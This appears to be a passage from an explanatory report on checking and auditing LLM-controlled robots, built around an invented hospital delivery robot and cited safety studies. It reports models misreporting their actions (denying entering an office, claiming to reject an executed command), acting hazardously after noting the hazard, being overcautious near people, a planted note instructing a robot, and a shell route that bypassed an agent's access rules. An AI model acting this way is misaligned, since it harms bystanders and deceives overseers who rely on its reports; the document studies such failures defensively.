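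The checker also has to confirm that each step had its expected effect. If `pick` fails but the software records the cooler as loaded, later checks will use the wrong state. After every manipulation, Thea gives a separate vision-language model the camera images and a description of the expected result, but not the planner's account. In a test on 90 moments from robot trials, this model correctly classified 93.3% as successful, failed or still in progress. In all six errors, it wrongly classified the moment as successful. This is the worse kind of error for the hospital robot, which could drive to Ward 3 without the cooler.

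### Hazards that the record does not list

No integrator can list every dangerous combination of objects. A record may contain the load limit and the arm's reach but have no rule against putting a phone in water. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *LEASH* that a conventional safety system can find a collision-free path for doing that.

The RoboRisk benchmark has 92 simulated tasks and 13 for a physical arm. Some requests are harmful from the start. Others become harmful because of the scene, such as moving a cup to a coaster when a laptop lies between them. A cat may jump into the basket where the robot is about to put a dumbbell, or a note on the table may contain an instruction to put a power bank in water. Some tasks depend on the robot's memory, as when a user asks for a pan and the robot must remember that it has been on the heat.

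Zhu and colleagues tested six current models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Without added protection, between 9.06% and 76.92% of runs were counted as harmful, depending on the model and setting. The count includes potential harm, such as carrying a knife over somebody's hand, even if the robot doesn't drop it. Claude Opus 5.5 dropped a phone into a bowl of water, and GPT-6 Astra carried a cup of milk over a power strip.

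Their safety system, LEASH, adds three checks by another AI model. A task gate looks at the request, an action gate at each proposed action, and a commit gate at operations such as opening the gripper or pouring. Each gate receives current camera images and a written safety policy, and returns a score s between 0 and 1. The software applies a simple rule with a threshold τ:

> allow if s > τ; otherwise reject

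Approval covers only the current task, action or operation, so the planner never has general permission to move the robot. With LEASH, the rate of harmful runs fell for all six planners, and four had no harmful runs on the physical robot. The study directly compared currently deployable models with and without the gates, but its thirteen physical tasks are too few to establish that harm is rare.

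A gate like this can recognise dangers that nobody wrote a rule for, but it provides no guarantee. It would be a poor way to enforce the battery reserve, because a model's score may vary on a check that simple subtraction can do reliably. For the hospital robot, the conventional checker should handle weights, charge, times and permissions, and a model-based gate could then look for hazards in the camera images. Neither should be able to overrule the other's refusal.

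### False refusals, delay and lost flexibility

A checker that rejects too many valid plans creates work for the staff and gives them a reason to bypass it. On one benchmark, Yidou-Weng and colleagues' constraints rejected 17% of the reference plans, which were correct by definition, because the information about what the robot could do with each object was incomplete. The hospital record could also lead the checker to reject valid plans at intermediate reaches, where the arm can probably lift more than the 3.0 kg limit.

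Liu and colleagues found no false refusals in their twelve normal rescue missions, but a checker that wrongly refused one mission in ten would still have a 28% chance of approving all twelve (0.9¹²). Planners can be too cautious as well. Zhu and colleagues found that some models hesitated when people were near the physical robot, though they completed similar tasks in simulation. A delivery robot that hesitated near people would make little progress in crowded hospital corridors.

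A robot can recover from some refusals by trying again. In tests of a pouring robot by Hong and colleagues, the motion software often failed to find a path to one grasp position but found a path to another. When the researchers removed the ability to retry, average success fell from 72.5% to 25.0%. Retrying makes sense if the new attempt changes something relevant, such as where the robot parks. It won't help if the cooler is over the weight limit, so a refusal should also show whether anyone has the authority to waive the limit.

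The delay depends mainly on whether the check calls a language model. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, adding the checker to the same prompt increased average planning time by 0.4 to 0.8 seconds, partly because the planner could revise a rejected plan once. Salfity and colleagues' system took 50 to 70 seconds to produce a behavior tree with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but finding and reading the robot's contract took most of that time. Once the model had the contract, it produced a new tree in 5 to 10 seconds in early tests.

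Model-based gates can be much slower. When Zhu and colleagues used a general-purpose model, GPT-6 Luna, each check took about 20 seconds, and a task needed at least ten checks. That adds more than three minutes, enough for the hospital robot to miss the corridor's closing time. They switched to specialised decision models that return only a score or a choice, and report that these add little time.

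Checks also restrict how a robot can do a job. BT-Agent can combine its skills in new ways, but a developer has to write and test any new skill. Liu and colleagues' planner chose from four approved workflows for each team. A hospital may accept such restrictions for deliveries, which are much the same every day, but they would seriously limit a robot that has to tidy unfamiliar rooms.

The restriction matters more as models get better at controlling robots directly. A checker can compare `pick(sample_cooler)` with the arm's load limit because the call identifies both the action and the object. If a model sends a stream of gripper positions instead, the checker can still enforce joint limits and forbidden areas, but no call marks when the arm takes the cooler's weight. The checker would have to detect the load with a force sensor after the lift begins, or require the model to declare the lift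 in advance.

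## Keeping the record correct and auditing what the robot did

A checker compares readings with the constraint record, so it can follow its procedure correctly and still approve a bad plan if either is faulty. The record may contain a wrong or outdated value, or omit a condition that matters. Even if the record is correct, the robot may have misperceived its own state or surroundings.

All four can happen to the invented hospital robot. Suppose a technician weighs the sample cooler empty and enters 2.6 kg instead of its full weight, 4.2 kg. The arm's limit at full reach is 3.0 kg, so the checker lets the robot lift the full cooler from the back of a bench, which is 1.2 kg over the limit. A reviewer might not notice the error, because 2.6 kg is a plausible weight for a cooler.

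An old battery can cause a similar problem. The record gives the capacity as 500 Wh. Suppose the battery monitor reports the charge as a percentage. At 33%, the checker calculates 165 Wh, just above the 164 Wh needed in the earlier example for the trip to Ward 3, including the 100 Wh reserve. If the battery has aged and now holds only 400 Wh when full, the robot actually has 132 Wh and finishes the trip with 68 Wh, which is below its reserve.

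The record also has no entry for tilt, so the checker would approve a plan to carry the cooler on its side. If the camera misidentifies a similar box as the cooler, the robot may pass every check and still deliver the wrong box.

The record's source and version fields help people find wrong and outdated values, but not a condition that has no entry at all.

### The qualification problem

Omissions are the hardest of these faults to eliminate. John McCarthy's 1980 paper *Circumscription* explains why with the example of crossing a river in a rowboat. The boat needs oars and rowlocks, which must be unbroken and fit each other. A programmer can keep adding conditions until the rule for using the boat is almost unusable, and somebody will still think of another. McCarthy called this the qualification problem.

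No finite list of preconditions for `pick` would cover every case. The hospital record's list, for example, doesn't require that the handle is dry, that the lid is closed or that the cooler isn't taped to the bench.

McCarthy's proposed solution, circumscription, is a way of reasoning from an incomplete list of obstacles. Suppose a program has a rule that a boat can cross the river unless something prevents it. The program assumes that the only obstacles are those that follow from its facts, and concludes that the boat can cross. If the fact that the boat leaks is added later, the program withdraws that conclusion. Ordinary logic doesn't allow this, because adding premises never invalidates a conclusion that already follows. Circumscription lets the program act without a complete list, but the crossing will still fail if the boat has a leak that is missing from the program's facts.

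The hospital record is stricter about the conditions it lists. If the robot can't read its battery level, for instance, it doesn't start. This solves the narrower problem of a listed condition whose current value is missing. The same policy can't cover unlisted conditions, because there is always another one the robot hasn't confirmed, so the robot would refuse every job.

In practice, a checker has to combine the two approaches. It requires evidence for each condition in the record and treats any unlisted condition as met. The integrator decides how much to leave to that assumption by choosing which conditions to list, so the list should be longer for blood samples than for newspapers.

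Checking the result of a step also helps. If the robot checks after `pick` whether the cooler has left the bench, it will detect failures caused by the tape, the wet handle and many other obstacles that nobody listed. But it detects them only after trying to lift the cooler, which is too late if the attempt spills the samples.

### Who keeps the record up to date

Whoever supplies the facts in a record also has to correct them. For example, a manufacturer may learn about a weak joint from other customers and lower its limits, which it could publish in a file for the Model Hardware Standard. TNW's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* gives the example of a vendor that uses such a file to limit the speeds and angles at which an AI may move a heavy robot arm.

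The integrator may have no further contract with the hospital once the robot is working, so there may be nobody to update the load limit when the gripper changes. Site rules probably change most often, and the people who change them may not know that a robot depends on them. If the pharmacy manager moves the corridor's closing time from 22:00 to 21:00, a new sign on the door is enough for the staff, but the robot will keep using the corridor after 21:00 until somebody edits the record.

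A yearly review could leave that entry wrong for months. It is safer to make one person at the hospital responsible for the record and to update it whenever something relevant changes, such as the gripper, software, battery or opening hours. Anyone who can write a record can also falsify it, so the hospital must verify each record's source before a checker relies on it.

### Preconditions drafted by a language model

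Language models can suggest conditions that people forgot to write down. *Enhancing Cognitive Robotics with Commonsense through LLM-Generated Preconditions and Subgoals* (Bachner and Gamliel, 2025) combines a conventional planner with Claude 4.5 Sonnet to do this. The planner tries each problem first. If it finds no plan, the language model looks for what is missing from the formal model and proposes a repair. If it finds one, the language model reviews the plan for common-sense omissions.

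In one test, the robot had to heat a bowl of soup and return it to the kitchen counter. Bachner and Gamliel had removed the action that starts the microwave, and the planner correctly reported that it could not solve the problem. The language model, given no hint about the flaw, identified that nothing could turn the microwave on and proposed the missing action.

Bachner and Gamliel describe the plan that came with this repair as complete and correct, but the printed version has two faults. It starts the microwave with the door open, and it never returns the soup to the counter, because its only journey is from the counter to the microwave. The conventional planner replans after each repair and would catch the missing return journey, because the goal requires it. It would catch the open door only if the new action had a closed door as a precondition, which is the sort of condition the language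 model was supposed to supply.

In the other test, the robot had to fetch a beer from a fridge, open it and put it on the table. Two conventional planners found seven-step plans that left the fridge open, because nothing in the goal or the formal model required it to be closed. The language model added a step to close it. By the same kind of common sense, it could probably suggest keeping a sample cooler upright, but it couldn't supply the closing time of Ward 3.

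The microwave test was easier than the usual problem with constraint records because removing an action left the planner with no plan, an obvious failure to investigate. A forgotten load limit would not stop the planner from finding a plan, so the language model would only review that plan. Bachner and Gamliel designed the review to look for unstated goals, such as not leaving a mess, rather than check whether the plan is valid. They report that their system succeeds more often than the planner alone, but these two cases are weak evidence that it would find a missing limit.

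The system also stores each plan and repair permanently and reuses them whenever the same starting state and goal recur, without checking whether the rules have changed. If the pharmacy corridor began closing earlier, the robot could receive a plan made for the old hours. Reuse saves time, but it also repeats wrong repairs. A person should therefore approve a drafted precondition before it enters the record, and the source field should show that a language model drafted it.

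### Checks learned from failures

A robot can also learn which conditions matter by failing. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *META-Robot*, describe a system that does this.

An AI agent writes a program for the robot, along with checks on the expected result of each step, such as "contact detected" or "cloth elevated". The software evaluates these checks before and after each skill runs. If a required check fails, the agent revises the code for that step and tries again, up to a set limit. If the whole task fails, the agent uses the results of all the checks to revise the program or the checks. Repairs that work go into a library with their checks for later tasks.

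Feng and colleagues tested the system with GPT-6 Astra on six groups of simulated tasks. Removing the checks lowered the success rate in every group by 9 to 20 percentage points, with the largest drop from 95.8% to 76.0%. ASPIRE, an earlier system, scored 60.0% on that same group, but comparing Feng and colleagues' system with and without the checks gives better evidence of the checks' effect because the rest of the system stayed the same.

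On a physical robot, the system succeeded in 44 of 56 trials. Two of the seven tasks, folding a thin towel and stacking biscuits on toast, never succeeded with vision alone. When the agent could also use force measurements from the robot's joints and gripper, each succeeded in five of eight trials. In another task, the robot used joint forces to tell apart three identical opaque bottles holding different amounts of water, and it chose correctly every time. The hospital robot could use a similar measurement to detect that a cooler listed at 2.6 kg weighs far more, but only once the arm has begun to lift it.

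A larger library did not always work better. Feng and colleagues gave the system random parts of its library and tested it on longer tasks it had not seen before:

| Share of library kept | Success with altered tasks | Success with swapped objects |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 50% | 31.8% | 21.2% |
| 75% | 40.2% | 8.0% |
| 100% | 37.0% | 8.2% |

There was only one random selection of each size, so the differences may be due to chance. Still, a record may not improve with every condition a robot adds to it.

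Most of these checks test the result of a skill after it has run, not its preconditions, so the robot usually has to fail before it learns anything. That is acceptable for a towel but not for permissions, because violating a permission often causes no failure that the robot could learn from.

### What an audit needs

People will sometimes have to find out afterwards why a robot did something. An audit is possible if a third party can use the log to establish which version of the record applied, which state the software read, which check ran, and why the checker allowed or refused the step. For the invented hospital robot, an entry might look like this:

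```
time:    4 December 2026, 22:01:10
job:     118, ordered with laboratory badge 2207
call:    navigate_to(ward_3), in progress
record:  delivery-2, version 4
read:    gripper: holding object, 0.2 s old
         escort badge: none, 1.0 s old
check:   pharmacy_corridor, hours and escort
result:  refused: loaded, no escort, after 22:00
action:  stopped before corridor door
```

The hospital has to keep version 4 of the record after version 5 replaces it, or the version number is useless. The log also needs an entry for each step the checker allowed. Otherwise, an auditor investigating an overloaded arm would find only refusals, none of them about the lift.

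A log can show that the checker worked as designed, but an auditor needs other evidence to find out whether its inputs were right:

| Possible cause | In the log | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | cooler listed at 2.6 kg | weigh the full cooler |
| Outdated value | capacity of 500 Wh | test the battery |
| Omitted condition | no check on tilt | leaking samples |
| Misperceived state | "sample cooler" in view | camera image from that moment |

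*Harnessing Agent Skills* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for software agents, whose "skills" are packages of instructions. A list of installed skills shows what was available to an agent, but an audit needs to link a skill's identity and version to the permission decisions and actions in a particular run. That link shows only that the skill was in use, not that it caused the outcome. In one of the paper's examples, a log shows that Claude opened a file of instructions, but this doesn't prove that it followed them. Similarly, a log entry showing that the planner received the constraint record would not show that the planner used it.

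Record-keeping seems to be a weak point in current systems. Xia and colleagues compared eight agent systems with a list of responsibilities, such as controlling permissions and keeping evidence. Of the 15 ratings of "partial" or "not established", 14 concerned evidence and feedback. None of this work was on robots, but MCP connects robots to the same kind of software.

They also found a way to run shell commands that bypassed one system's rules for file access. A hospital robot could have a similar gap if a technician's test program can drive the wheels without going through the checker. The checker's log would then be accurate but incomplete, so an auditor should compare it with the motor controller's record of movements.

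### Why the planner's account is not enough

A planner's own account of what happened can be wrong, although asking the planner would be easier, since a language model can explain its actions in ordinary sentences. In tests by Bajrami and colleagues, for example, GPT-4o-mini wrote that it had rejected a command it had carried out.

*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) reports tests, done for Anthropic, of the five latest generally available Claude models. The models faced six everyday situations, first as written hypotheticals and then in control of a simulated robot. They were nearly always honest and harmless in the written versions. In the simulator, Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in 62 of 100 runs, although it knew or suspected that it had, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a knife to a toddler in 30 of 100 runs.

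Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the tests to provoke failures, so the percentages don't indicate how often this would happen in a real building. They also found that the models often misunderstood their surroundings. A planner may therefore give a false account because it has mistaken one room for another, or it may deny something it believes it did. The hospital can't tell from the planner's answer which of these happened. In either case, a log of the robot's position would show whether it entered the office.

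Auditors also cannot rely on a planner's warning about a hazard as evidence that the planner avoided it. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) gave six models harmless-sounding instructions in scenes that contained a hidden hazard. The models chose hazardous actions in 14% of cases when they answered questions about an imagined robot, and in 47% when they controlled a simulated arm. Open-weight models accounted for most of the increase. In 73% of the unsafe episodes, the model had pointed out the hazard before it acted.

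### Checking plans and logs in temporal logic

If an auditor can't rely on the planner's account, a program can compare the robot's behaviour with exact rules. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SENTINEL*, do this with temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes one sequence of states. It includes the operators G for "always", F for "eventually" and U for "until". Three invented rules for the hospital robot would be:

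> G (loaded ∧ in corridor ∧ night → escorted)
>
> F (empty cooler returned)
>
> (¬ on Ward 3) U disinfected

The symbols ∧, → and ¬ mean "and", "implies" and "not". With the standard definition of U, the third formula also requires the robot to be disinfected at some point, even if it never goes to Ward 3. The hospital may not have intended that, so someone should check formulas like this against a few example days.

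SENTINEL tests a language model at three stages. First, the model translates safety rules into LTL, and a program checks whether each translation is logically equivalent to a correct one. Next, the model writes a plan, and the program checks it against the correct formulas. Finally, because the model's output varies, it generates the detailed actions several times, and a simulator runs every version.

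The program merges these runs into a tree that branches wherever they differ. It checks the tree with computation tree logic (CTL), which adds A for "on all paths" and E for "on at least one path". AG applied to a rule means the rule holds at every moment of every run in the tree. If the rule fails, the program returns the sequence of states that broke it.

The table gives results for three of the models, as percentages:

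| Model | Rules translated correctly | Plans that were safe and reached the goal | Runs that were safe and reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4 | 86.9 | 51.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.4 | 87.7 | 41.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 84.5 | 88.8 | 15.0 |

The runs took place in a different simulator from the plans, so the drop in the last column can't be attributed entirely to execution. Still, DeepSeek did best at translating and planning but far worse than the other two when its actions ran. Some hazards, such as a phone that ends up too close to water, appear only during execution, so a hospital that audited only the approved plans would miss them.

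Zhan and colleagues also tried using a language model as the judge. It correctly labelled 95% of the safe runs but missed nearly 83% of the unsafe ones, either by calling them safe or by identifying the wrong part as unsafe. When Claude Opus 4.7 could revise its actions up to three times in response to feedback, the formal checker's feedback improved safety by 10.8% and the judge's by 5.2%. Both improved task success by about the same amount. A conventional program is therefore much better than a second language model at checking whether a robot followed rules that can be written as formulas.

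SENTINEL can detect violations but can't guarantee there are none, because it examines only sampled runs. It also assumes that the simulator supplies the true state, whereas a real robot's log contains what the sensors reported. If a badge reader wrongly recorded an escort, the log would show the robot complying with the corridor rule even though it was alone.

The same formulas could be applied to a hospital robot's log. The log is a single sequence of states, so LTL would be enough. Zhan and colleagues left out deadlines because current household simulators don't keep time accurately. In a real log with reliable timestamps, a program could subtract one time from another to check whether the samples were out of the refrigerator longer than allowed.

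### The EU Machinery Regulation

Law may eventually determine some of what a robot's documentation and log contain. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) on machinery replaces a 2006 directive. TNW reports that it applies from 20 January 2027 and is the first EU machinery law to cover AI-based safety functions and machines whose behaviour evolves. Annex III contains the Regulation's safety requirements, including those for control systems, and Annex IV covers technical documentation. Those annexes are a good starting point for an integrator designing a record and a log.

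According to the European Parliament's summary, an outside body, rather than the manufacturer, must assess six categories of higher-risk products. One category is safety components that use machine learning and have fully or partly "self-evolving behaviour".

TNW suggests that a file limiting a robot arm's speed and angles performs a safety function, so its author may have written a regulated safety component. This is the outlet's interpretation, not a legal ruling. A record written by people and enforced by a conventional checker doesn't learn, so it probably falls outside the self-evolving category. A system that adds its own checks after each failure, as META-Robot does, would be harder to exclude from that category if people's safety depended on those checks.

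The rules specific to AI are still unsettled. In 2026, the EU changed its AI Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus, which the Council gave final approval in late June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). Ståhl and Romani explain in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (2026) that the package removed machinery from the Act's directly applicable rules for high-risk systems. The European Commission has until August 2028 to add AI safeguards to the Machinery Regulation instead.

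Ståhl and Romani object to the delay and describe an imaginary forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person, so its emergency brake never engages. The driver has no record that would show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. They argue that technical standards may help in the meantime but can't create protections the law doesn't guarantee. A hospital can use its contract with the robot's supplier to require a log suitable for investigating such a failure.
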